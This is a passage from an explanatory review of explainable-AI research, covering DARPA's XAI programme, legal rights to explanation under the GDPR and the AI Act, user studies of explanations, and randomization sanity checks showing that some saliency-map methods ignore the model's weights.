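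The programme had three strands of research: building more explainable models, designing interfaces to present the explanations, and using psychology to learn what makes an explanation effective. For the models, DARPA suggested modifying deep networks to learn more explainable features, using simpler models such as short lists of rules, or approximating a trained model from its inputs and outputs, as LIME does. Saliency maps were therefore only a small part of the plan. Raytheon BBN's team, for example, combined Grad-CAM with written statements, similar cases from the training data, and reasons for rejecting other answers.

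DARPA thought this work was necessary because of what it called an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability. Deep learning was often the most accurate method but the hardest to explain, while decision trees were less accurate but easier to explain. Gunning illustrated the tension with a graph of about a dozen techniques, labelled "notional", meaning that it was not based on measurements.

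### How DARPA judged an explanation

Eleven teams worked on models and interfaces, a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha wrote that measuring an explanation's effectiveness takes experiments on people, because it depends on how the explanation helps them, although an automatic measure would be convenient. The evaluation plan had users perform a task with full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, and a conventional system that could not explain its decisions. Comparing users with and without explanations isolates the effect of the explanations, and the comparison with the conventional system shows whether making a model explainable has reduced its accuracy.

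The evaluators measured users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance on the task, and their trust in the system. DARPA wanted appropriate trust rather than simply more trust. Gunning and Aha define appropriate trust as the user's ability to know when to trust the system's recommendations and when not to.

Explanations that merely persuade users to accept every label can look successful in a study that measures only accuracy. Suppose a doctor working alone classifies 70% of scans correctly, and a network classifies 80% correctly. If explanations persuade her to accept every label, her accuracy rises to 80%, but she no longer catches any of the network's mistakes. A doctor with appropriate trust would catch some of them and could do better than the network.

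Gunning and Aha had no separate measure of faithfulness. Users rated how accurate an explanation seemed, which measures only plausibility. The closest thing to a test of faithfulness was a test of understanding, in which users predicted what the system would do in new situations. False explanations should lead to wrong predictions. But the test covers only the situations the experimenters include, so it could miss the corner neuron just as ordinary testing could.

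*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by DARPA's Turek from July 2021, reports that 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. About 10,800 did so unsupervised, for example on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks, and researchers guided the other 1,900. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved their performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases.

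If that last finding holds up, it is the most important, because users need to withhold trust when an answer is wrong. But Turek's slides don't give effect sizes, and the source he credits is a report from May 2019, two years before the programme ended. The preference for explanations is weak evidence, since people might well prefer a false explanation to none.

In a more informative example from Turek, researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built software that explains its diagnosis of a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by showing radiologists well-chosen training examples. In a user study, radiologists predicted the algorithm's answer better than they predicted the patient's actual condition. This suggests that the examples taught them something about the algorithm, including where it goes wrong, and did not just remind them what a collapsed lung looks like.

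### The right to an explanation

People whose loan applications are rejected by a computer are in a weaker position than analysts, who can ignore a computer's recommendations. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied since May 2018, gives such applicants some protection. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make them if a contract requires it or the person consents, but the person can then demand human intervention and contest the outcome. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase "explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding.

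In 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* that the GDPR would in effect give people a right to have algorithmic decisions explained. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the input features relate to the prediction, such as which features mattered most. Feature attribution methods were meant to show this, and the paper gave researchers a legal reason to develop them.

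Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works, which a company can give in advance, from an explanation of why it reached a particular decision, which a company can give only afterwards. They argued that the binding articles require only the first kind. Lawmakers had considered a right to have individual decisions explained, but put it in the preamble instead of the articles. Wachter and colleagues also pointed out that the word "solely" in Article 22 could let a company avoid the article by involving a person in the decision.

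They were right that the text is weaker than Goodman and Flaxman had claimed, but the EU Court of Justice has since read it more generously. In Case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that Article 15 gives her a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the system used and how. Sending her the algorithm or a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not follow it. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the interests of both sides.

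The ruling calls for both faithfulness and intelligibility. The Court suggested that a company might provide both by telling the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed such explanations, called counterfactual explanations, in 2017. For example, the two-neuron scan reader would have given the scan with a lung brightness of 0.6 and a dark corner a different label if the lung brightness had been 0.45 or less. A patient could understand this truthful explanation and a court could check it, but it does not mention the corner neuron.

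Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation even when a decision is not fully automated. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those that run critical infrastructure. The list includes software for hiring and credit scoring. Someone whom such a decision significantly affects, and who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system must provide these explanations, though it may not have built the system and may know little about how it works.

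In 2026 the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the main rules on Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so the right formally applies already. But the right only covers high-risk systems, and the section of the Act that determines which Annex III systems count as high-risk was postponed. A company could therefore argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027, and the timetable leaves unclear whether that is correct.

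Neither law clearly helps a patient whose scan a network has labelled "diseased". If a doctor makes the final decision, it might not count as solely automated, although the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Software that reads scans is usually high-risk under the AI Act because it is a medical device, but medical devices fall under Annex I, and Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III.

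### Objections from within the field

Some of the sharpest critics of interpretability research were themselves researchers who wanted understandable models. Zachary Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that papers called models interpretable without saying what the word meant. Some researchers wanted trust, while others wanted fairness, insight into causes, or confidence that a model would work in new conditions. They also disagreed on whether an interpretable model had to be simple enough for a person to work through by hand, have parts that each make sense, or merely come with a post-hoc explanation. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, nobody can work through a linear model with thousands of inputs in a reasonable time, so by that standard it is less interpretable than a small neural network. Lipton also thought "trust" was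 vague, since it might mean believing that a model is accurate or just feeling comfortable with it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim made a related complaint about evaluation, which they thought too often relied on researchers knowing interpretability when they saw it. They proposed three levels of testing, each less demanding than the last. The first and most convincing has real users do their real work, such as radiologists making diagnoses. The second gives ordinary people a simplified task. The third involves no people and measures a formal property of the explanation, such as its length. Results from the less demanding tests are useful only if they predict results from the more demanding ones, and researchers have to show that they do. Much of the data from DARPA's 10,800 unsupervised participants probably came from the second level.

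Cynthia Rudin rejected post-hoc explanation for decisions with serious consequences. In her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argued that an explanation that always agreed with the black box would be an equivalent model, making the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees in only 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are. She also showed saliency maps of a husky in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks much like the evidence for "transverse flute". Like the highlighted snow in the LIME experiment, the maps did not identify what the network had detected.

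This leaves the objection that understandable models are less accurate. Rudin replied that for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as ages and criminal records, the difference is often negligible. She reproduced the graph from DARPA's announcement and called it a fictional depiction of the trade-off. Her main counterexample concerned COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Her group's method produced a model that predicts a new arrest within two years if any of three rules applies:

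- the person is 18 to 20 and male
- the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences

Rudin's list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. DARPA had cited her earlier work on rule lists as a promising direction in its call for proposals, but assumed that such models would perform less well. On tabular data, Rudin seems to be right that they need not. Her case is weaker for images and text, where a single pixel or letter means almost nothing and the network has to construct useful features. Her group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, but working out what such a comparison responds to is much harder than reading three rules.

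A transparent model also does not guarantee that people will use it well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reported experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula and others only its predictions, and the model used either two or eight features of each apartment. People who saw a formula with two features were best at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely. People who saw the formula were also worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake. Because the formula described the model exactly, an unfaithful explanation cannot account for these results. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded participants.

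### Better decisions or more confidence

Researchers have run many user studies of explanations since then. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) sorted 97 papers reporting such studies by what they measured: trust, understanding, usability, or how well people and AI performed together. An explanation can improve one of these and harm another.

A group at Carnegie Mellon University tested popular explanation methods while trying to help conference organisers match submitted papers to reviewers. As a stand-in for the real task, 271 online participants matched short summaries to the articles they came from, some with highlights from these methods. Most of those who saw the highlights believed they were helpful, and the highlights made people more confident, but these participants matched less accurately than people without highlights. Highlights that the researchers designed specifically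 for the task did improve accuracy. The group also worked with professional fraud analysts in online commerce. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), the group's article on AIhub, concludes from both projects that popular, general-purpose methods do not improve performance on the tasks that motivated them.

Researchers in Linz got a better result in an online experiment where 410 participants went on a virtual mushroom hunt. An app classified each mushroom from a photograph, and participants had to pick the edible ones. One group also saw which parts of the photograph had influenced the app, along with similar examples. This group made better decisions, and its trust more closely matched the app's reliability. Extra information about how the AI worked made no difference. JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* draws the same conclusion about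 visual explanations from three studies, one of them at a science and art festival. Because participants saw the highlighted regions and examples together, the online experiment cannot show which of them helped.

Some of the best recent evidence comes from studies of doctors. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Tirtha Chanda and colleagues had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. The AI's explanations pointed out the features that dermatologists themselves look for. Compared with an AI system that gave only a diagnosis, the explanations raised accuracy slightly, by 2.8 percentage points, or about one more correct diagnosis in 36. In an earlier study by the same group, explanations made dermatologists more confident and more trusting, but did not clearly make them more accurate than AI support alone.

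These results conflict less than they seem to. The explanations that helped gave people something they could use in their own judgement, such as a feature of a mole that a dermatologist knows how to assess. The highlights in the matching study showed what had influenced a model, which was not necessarily what participants needed to compare two texts. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who worked on one of DARPA's teams, similarly concluded that explanations have to be highly tailored to the situation. People also differ within a single situation. After studying 69 participants, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues found that they had to ask whom their explanations served well, whom they did not, and when.

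For DARPA's purposes, the quality of an explanation depends partly on its reader. The formula of the two-neuron scan reader is a complete explanation for an engineer but no explanation for most patients, although it is equally true for both. The same explanation can also become better if its reader learns more or has more time. Other properties of an explanation do not depend on who is looking at it. For example, researchers can replace a network's weights with random numbers and check whether the saliency map changes, without recruiting participants.

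## Tests that showed some saliency maps ignore the model, 2016 to 2018

If a saliency map shows how a network reached its answer, changing the network or the answer should usually change the map. The example pictures published with most early methods could not show whether it did. Between 2016 and 2018, several groups of researchers tested this by changing one thing at a time and recomputing the maps. With some popular methods, the map stayed much the same when the researchers asked about a different label, and even when they replaced the network's weights with random numbers.

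### Explaining a different neuron

The gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation all run a network backwards from the neuron or label that the user wants to explain. The result also depends on a record of which neurons were active in the forward run and which activation each max pooling step selected. In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether the result depends more on the chosen neuron or on the record. They kept the record from one photograph fixed and started the backward run from the most active neuron, then from another neuron chosen at random, and then from a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer. In deep layers, the resulting pictures barely differed, whether the method was DeconvNet, the gradient, or a combination of the two that closely resembles guided backpropagation.

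The gradient maps did tend to fall on the main object in a photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi used them with a segmentation program to separate objects from backgrounds in 4,276 photographs, and got 82.8% of the pixels right. Another method, which had also learned from boxes drawn around objects in 60,000 images, got 84.4%. But a fixed blob in the middle of every picture got 79.0%, more than DeconvNet's 75.9%. The network had learned labels for only 215 of the 445 object categories in the test, so a map can find an object that the network was not trained to label. This further weakens the evidence for gradient maps from the localization results that Simonyan and colleagues had reported.

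### Shifting the input

A map can also change when it should stay the same. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a fixed picture m to every input and adjusted the network to compensate. If a first-layer neuron computes w·x + b, its new bias is b − w·m, so its activation and the network's output stay the same for every image. Kindermans and colleagues argued that the explanation should also stay the same, a requirement they called input invariance.

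A network with one input shows the problem. Let f(x) = 2x, and add 3 to every input, so that z = x + 3. The adjusted network is g(z) = 2z − 6. At x = 1, and the corresponding z = 4, both networks output 2 and have a gradient of 2. But gradient times input gives 2 × 1 = 2 for the first network and 2 × 4 = 8 for the second, as does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. If the baseline moves with the data, from 0 to 3, Integrated Gradients gives (4 − 3) × 2 = 2 for the second network, the same as for the first.

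Kindermans and colleagues ran the experiment on a network that classified handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. They shifted the pixel values from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0. This changed the maps from gradient times input, LRP, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, but not those from the gradient and guided backpropagation. The Integrated Gradients maps stayed the same if the baseline was a black image in the new range, but they changed even with that baseline when the researchers added a checkerboard pattern instead of a single number.

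They then showed that someone could choose the explanation in advance. To make gradient times input produce a map s for an image x, the shift has to be

m = s / gradient − x

In the one-input network, a desired score of 8 requires a shift of 8/2 − 1 = 3, the shift used above, and a score of 100 would require a shift of 49. The researchers chose a hand-drawn cat as the desired map and limited the shift so that the digit stayed visible. Gradient times input, LRP, and Integrated Gradients with either baseline then produced a map of the cat as the explanation for the network's classification of a digit.

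The trick works on Integrated Gradients only because the cat is added to the input but not to the baseline. Adding it to the baseline as well would restore the original scores exactly, but users can do that only if they know how the data was prepared. Kindermans and colleagues pointed out that a person would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but might miss a similar manipulation in a model of sound or text. They still considered saliency methods valuable for gaining intuition about a network.

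### Reconstructing the image

Guided backpropagation passed the input-shift test, but its maps have a different fault. According to Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, the method partly reconstructs the input image. They proved this for a network with random weights and a single convolutional layer. Let y be one of the small image patches that the filters pass over, w_i the weights of filter i, and v_i the weight that connects the filter's neuron at that patch to the label's score. Apart from a scaling factor, guided backpropagation turns the patch into

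Σ ReLU(v_i) × [w_i·y > 0] × w_i

The bracket is 1 if the neuron was active and 0 otherwise. Random filters point in all directions, but the ones that respond to y all point at least partly towards it. In the sum, their sideways components cancel, but their components along y add up because the weights ReLU(v_i) are never negative. The result is approximately a copy of the patch. This happens at every patch, so the whole image reappears. The label affects only the v_i, which in a random network are unrelated to the filters' directions, so the image looks the same for every label.

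The gradient uses v_i instead of ReLU(v_i). About half of these weights are negative, so the contributions cancel and the map is random noise, which is a reasonable explanation of a network that has learned nothing. DeconvNet also gives noise in this simple network, because it omits the bracket and adds up filters that point in all directions. But if the network has max pooling, DeconvNet behaves much like guided backpropagation, because pooling mostly selects active neurons.

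The reconstruction needs enough filters for the averages to stabilise, and how many depends on the patch size. For patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimated that about a thousand filters would keep the error below 0.1. The effect is much weaker without small patches. In their experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a network whose 70,000 neurons each took in the whole image.

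The proof assumes random filters, so it does not directly apply to trained networks. For these, Nie and colleagues relied on a looser argument and on experiments with VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. After training, some image patches, such as those without edges, activate few filters and disappear from the map. This removes much of the background and makes the map look more selective, but the selection hardly depends on the label. The map barely changed when the researchers kept the trained convolutional layers but randomized the weights in the final layers, where the network chooses between labels.

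Nie and colleagues also computed maps for two randomly chosen labels on each of 10,000 photographs. The two gradient maps differed far more, on average, than the two maps from DeconvNet or guided backpropagation. This seems to contradict Mahendran and Vedaldi, who had found that gradient maps depend little on the neuron. The findings probably differ because Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the maps by eye, whereas Nie and colleagues measured differences between pixels. Two gradient maps can cover the same object and still differ at most of its pixels.

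In another experiment, Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the maps from DeconvNet and guided backpropagation stayed almost the same despite the new classification.

### Randomizing weights and labels

In October 2018, Adebayo and colleagues turned such checks into two general tests. One, the parameter randomization test, relies on the fact that everything a network has learned is in its weights. The tester computes a map for an image, replaces trained weights with random ones, and computes the map again. If the two maps are alike, the method can't help anyone find out what the network learned or why it makes mistakes.

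Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in two ways. In cascading randomization, they started at the output and worked back towards the image until no trained weights were left. They did this in 17 steps on Inception v3, an image classifier whose layers are grouped into blocks. In the other version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else, to see which layers a map depends on.

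The data randomization test checks whether a saliency map depends on the relationship between images and their labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 4 might have the label 7, and trained a new network on the result. The network memorized the shuffled labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images but doing no better than chance on new ones. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They gave the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stays the same after such a change, it doesn't depend on the relationship between the scan and the correct diagnosis.

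The Inception v3 network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers also trained smaller networks, with and without convolutional layers, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST). They ran the parameter test on all of these networks and the data test only on the smaller ones.

They compared the maps by eye and with four measures of similarity. The structural similarity index and a correlation between the directions of the edges in the two maps both compare visual structure. The other two measures are rank correlations, which compare how the maps order the pixels by score. A rank correlation is 1 if the orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. One version uses the scores as they are, and the other drops their signs first.

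Dropping the signs can change the correlation considerably. Suppose a map gives four pixels the scores 4, −3, 2 and −1, and after randomization the scores are 4, 3, −2 and −1. The two maps are identical without signs, so their rank correlation is 1, but it is only 0.2 when the signs are kept. The second pixel changed from counting against the label to counting for it, and the third did the reverse.

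Earlier in 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had claimed more broadly, in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, that networks with random weights produce explanations similar to those of trained networks. They had compared maps for 200 images from each collection, ignoring signs. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about* that the Integrated Gradients maps were similar because the comparison dropped the signs and counted black pixels, whose scores are zero for any network. The October paper replaced the earlier one and reported the correlation with and without signs.

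### Which methods passed

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, as their maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights and when they randomized the labels. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. On every network, their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomized. The researchers also used a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones. They could hardly distinguish guided backpropagation's map for the trained network from its map for a network with entirely random weights.

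Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After the researchers randomized several blocks of Inception v3, they could still make out a bird in the maps, so a person judging by eye might miss the change. The unsigned correlation and both structural measures also showed a strong resemblance to the original maps. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, matching the plain gradient's on this network.

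The bird stays visible because both methods multiply the gradients by the image, at least approximately. Suppose the bird's pixels have a brightness of about 10 and the background's about 1. If the gradients are random and roughly −1 or 1, the scores will be about −10 or 10 on the bird and −1 or 1 elsewhere. A display that ignores signs will show a bright bird on a dark background. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying the same image by two different sets of random numbers. The image dominated both products, especially if it had many zero pixels, as handwritten digits do.

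Only some saliency methods, therefore, ignore the model's weights. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM do so, or nearly so, on the networks tested. The gradient and Grad-CAM depend on the weights, as do the scores from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, although a careless display of those scores can hide the dependence.

The data randomization test was also less clear-cut for guided backpropagation. Its maps changed visibly when the network had learned shuffled labels, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit and so would have looked plausible. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could similarly mistake maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input for legitimate explanations.

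Whether a method passes depends partly on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues set no numerical threshold, and on Inception v3, Grad-CAM and the two methods that failed had the highest scores on the structural similarity index. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, which may make any two of them look similar by this measure. The other evidence favours Grad-CAM, but "passed" summarises several comparisons.

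The next table compares the results of the parameter test with those of Kindermans and colleagues. A reliable method should give the same map after an input shift that leaves the output unchanged, but a different map after the weights are randomized.

| Method | Map after an input shift | Map after randomizing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Same | Different |
| Guided backpropagation | Same | Almost the same |
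| Gradient times input | Different | Looks similar, signs differ |
| Integrated Gradients | Depends on shift and baseline | Looks similar, signs differ |
| Grad-CAM | Not tested | Different |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Not tested | Almost the same |

Guided backpropagation's good result in the first column means little given the second, because a method that mostly redraws the image will produce nearly the same map when the network's biases change. The gradient does well in both columns but still has the saturation problem, which neither test was designed to detect.

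### One changed weight

The two-pixel network from the comparison of methods shows how guided backpropagation can miss a change in the weights. Its formula was

f = 2 × ReLU(x1 + x2) − 1 × ReLU(x1 − x2)

At the input (3, 1), the network's output was 8 − 2 = 6. Changing the second output weight from −1 to −5 makes the output 8 − 10 = −2. If a positive score means "diseased", the diagnosis has changed.

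This changes the gradient from (1, 3) to (−3, 7), since pixel x1 now receives 2 − 5 = −3 and x2 receives 2 + 5 = 7. Brightening x1 used to raise the score and now lowers it. Guided backpropagation gives (2, 2) both before and after the change, because it discards the negative signal at the difference neuron, whether that signal is −1 or −5.

With a black baseline, the Integrated Gradients scores change from (3, 3) to (−9, 7), and the new scores correctly add up to −2. A display that drops the signs and then scales the largest score to 1 would show the old scores as (1, 1) and the new ones as about (1, 0.78). The two pictures would look much alike, although x1 now counts heavily against the label.

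In such a small network, guided backpropagation's scores respond to only some weight changes. If the second output weight became +5, the signal would pass, and the scores would be (7, −3). The example therefore doesn't fully explain the near-total failure on Inception v3. A plausible explanation, based on the argument of Nie and colleagues, is that the effects of individual weights average out when hundreds of filters process each patch, leaving the image.

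### The comparison with edge detectors

An edge detector marks places in an image where the brightness changes sharply, using no network and no training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found a striking resemblance. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps that looked most like edges, and they were also the methods that hardly responded to randomization.

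An edge detector's output can seem to explain a network's label for an image, even though it would be the same for any other label. If a network classifies a photograph as a bird, the edges will include the outline of the beak and wings, and a viewer who knows the label will find them relevant. Adebayo and colleagues warned that this is confirmation bias.

A saliency map's resemblance to an edge detector's output doesn't prove that the method ignores the network, because objects have edges and a faithful map might also follow them. Nie and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that, for a trained network, guided backpropagation also removed parts of the background that a simple edge detector kept. The main evidence that some methods ignore the network is the randomization tests. The resemblance to edge detection explains why people who relied on looking at the maps had not noticed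 the problem.

To find out where the edges come from, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with only one convolutional layer. It passes a single filter of 3 by 3 weights over the image, applies ReLU, and adds up all the activations. The gradient at a pixel is then

Σ a × w

The sum covers the nine filter positions that include the pixel. For each position, w is the filter weight that falls on the pixel, and a is 1 if the neuron there was active and 0 otherwise. The image's brightness affects the gradient only by determining which neurons are active. In a uniform region the pattern of active neurons is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge the pattern can change, and the gradient changes with it.

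A simple example is a single row of pixels with the values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 and a filter with the weights 2 and −1, so that each neuron computes 2 times one pixel minus the next pixel. In the dark region the result is 2 − 1 = 1, and in the bright region it is 10 − 5 = 5, so the neurons in both regions are active. At the boundary it is 2 − 5 = −3, so that neuron is inactive. Leaving out the two ends of the row, the gradient for the second to fifth pixels is 1, −1, 2 and 1. It differs from 1 only at the boundary between dark and bright, even though the weights are arbitrary and the network has learned nothing.

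This calculation is for the plain gradient, which passed the randomization tests. New weights change its values, but edges can still appear in the map. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the convolutional structure itself causes some of the edge-like appearance. They suggested only tentatively that the same happens in networks with many layers.

They also analysed a linear model, f(x) = w·x, but mistakenly gave its Integrated Gradients scores as (x − baseline) × w/2, half the correct value. Under the standard definition, which Sundararajan and Taly restate, the scores are (x − baseline) × w, because the gradient is w at every point between the baseline and the input, and so is its average. For f(x) = 2x at x = 1 with a baseline of 0, the printed formula gives 1, but the score should be 2, the full rise in the output. Halving every score doesn't change their order, so the mistake doesn't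 affect the experiments.

### Guidance for choosing a method

The researchers who ran these tests worked within explainability research. Adebayo and most of his co-authors were at Google Brain. Been Kim and Finale Doshi-Velez had called for more rigorous evaluation, and Kim had helped develop SmoothGrad, one of the methods tested. Kim and Adebayo had also worked on the input-shift paper. Adebayo and his co-authors offered the randomization tests as guidance for people who design or choose explanation methods, "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

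Adebayo and colleagues advised starting with the task when choosing an explanation method. Every method has some invariances, which are changes to the data or the model that leave its output the same. If one of these is incompatible with the task, the user can reject the method without further testing. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether its scan-reading network has learned to rely on letters in the corner of the image needs a method whose output depends on what the network has learned, which rules out guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues left open whether maps that do not depend on the weights might still reveal something about a network's architecture, since even an untrained convolutional network processes images in a non-trivial way. Such maps would suit only tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

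The tests are more useful for ruling methods out than for showing that they work, because a method can pass without explaining anything. For example, a program that scrambled the network's weights and displayed them as pixel scores would pass the parameter randomization test, since its picture would change whenever the weights changed.

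## Disputes over those tests, and trials with planted faults, since 2018

Critics of the randomization tests mostly accepted that a saliency map should depend on the network it explains, but they disputed whether the experiments had measured this. A map can stay the same because the method ignores the network, but also because of how the researchers displayed it, which pictures they chose, or how little of the network they had changed. Other researchers ran more practical trials, in which they trained networks with known faults and checked whether saliency maps exposed those faults.

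### Signs, black pixels and brightness

The earliest reply, from Sundararajan and Taly, concerned only Integrated Gradients on handwritten digits. Nearly 80% of the pixels in these images are typically black, and black pixels always score zero. These shared zeros inflate a rank correlation. When they compared two lists of random positive numbers, setting half of the positions to zero in both lists raised the correlation above 0.8.

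They then repeated the comparison between trained and randomized networks on 50 digits. The original measure gave a correlation of nearly 1. Leaving out the black pixels reduced it to about 0.4, and keeping the signs reduced it to 0. The brightness of the image is enough to produce the 0.4 without any contribution from the networks, since multiplying the same digit by two sets of random numbers gave an average correlation of 0.42.

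This objection was right about the numbers, and Adebayo and colleagues took account of it in their October paper. Its implications for the pictures are less clear. Sundararajan and Taly pointed out that stretching every map to the full range of brightness hides how large the scores are. On randomized networks, the scores' total shrank towards zero. A display that included the total and showed positive and negative scores separately might warn a user that something was wrong. Adebayo and colleagues argued in a footnote that such properties would not affect how people perceive the maps. Neither group tested this on people.

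Brightness also explains much of the results with photographs. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, randomized an Inception network layer by layer, starting from the output. They computed Integrated Gradients with and without its final multiplication by each pixel's distance from the baseline. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third layer on, and their structural similarity to the original maps was about half what it was with the multiplication.

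On text, the multiplication made little difference. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used BERT, a language model, which they had further trained to distinguish positive from negative sentences. BERT represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, so the researchers added up the scores of the numbers in each list to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores partly cancelled, the maps no longer showed an outline of the input, and after randomization they typically had almost nothing in common with the originals.

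The samples were small, with ten examples and ten randomizations per layer. The results mostly confirm the diagnosis that Adebayo and colleagues had already offered, but show that it depends on the kind of data. Kokhlikyan and colleagues sensibly advise users to compare maps with and without the multiplication, although the scores without it no longer add up to the change in output. The criticism of guided backpropagation still stands, because that method does not multiply by the input and still fails on photographs.

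### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images could have distorted the original results. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct explanation of a trained network will highlight the digit. A network with random weights may respond to the same strokes because the picture contains nothing else. The maps for the two networks can therefore match even when the saliency method is sound. Yona and Greenfeld argued that photographs of single, centred objects might have the same problem.

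They designed tasks in which a trained network has to rely on one of several things in an image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both were 99% accurate. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a particular group of five categories. The network for this task was about 77% accurate. In the examples they published, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that determined the label. The maps for random networks looked clearly different.

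This refutes the broadest version of the claim, that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also concludes that a failed test shows a problem with a particular combination of method, network and task. But the maps did stay almost the same on ordinary photographs and on ordinary X-rays, which are the kind hospitals have. The new evidence also consists of example maps that readers must compare by eye, and that kind of judgement had misled people before.

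Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a model with a method that ignores it. They make a more damaging suggestion, which is that the test may be too weak to be of much use, since on their tasks both methods pass. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, had already shown that a small modification could turn a failure into a pass. They computed gradient times input for every label and let the labels compete for each pixel. A pixel that scores 2 for "dog" and 3 for "cat" disappears from the map for "dog". (For negative scores, the lowest one wins.)

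In a network with random weights, each of k labels is equally likely to win a pixel, so by their estimate a pixel disappears with probability 1 − 1/k. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, about one pixel in a thousand would remain, leaving the map almost blank, so the method passes the test. A trained network's map keeps more pixels because the gradient for the chosen label is correlated with the image. The competition may well be an improvement, since it removes pixels that support every label equally. But the method passes because of how it is constructed, so the result is little evidence that the remaining pixels are the right ones.

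In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients on three networks that draw boxes around objects and label them. Judging 15 images by eye, they found that the outcome depended more on the network than on the method. For EfficientDet-D0, part of the reason is that the network has no ReLUs. Guided backpropagation differs from the gradient only at ReLUs, so on this network it is the same as the gradient.

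### What randomization leaves in place

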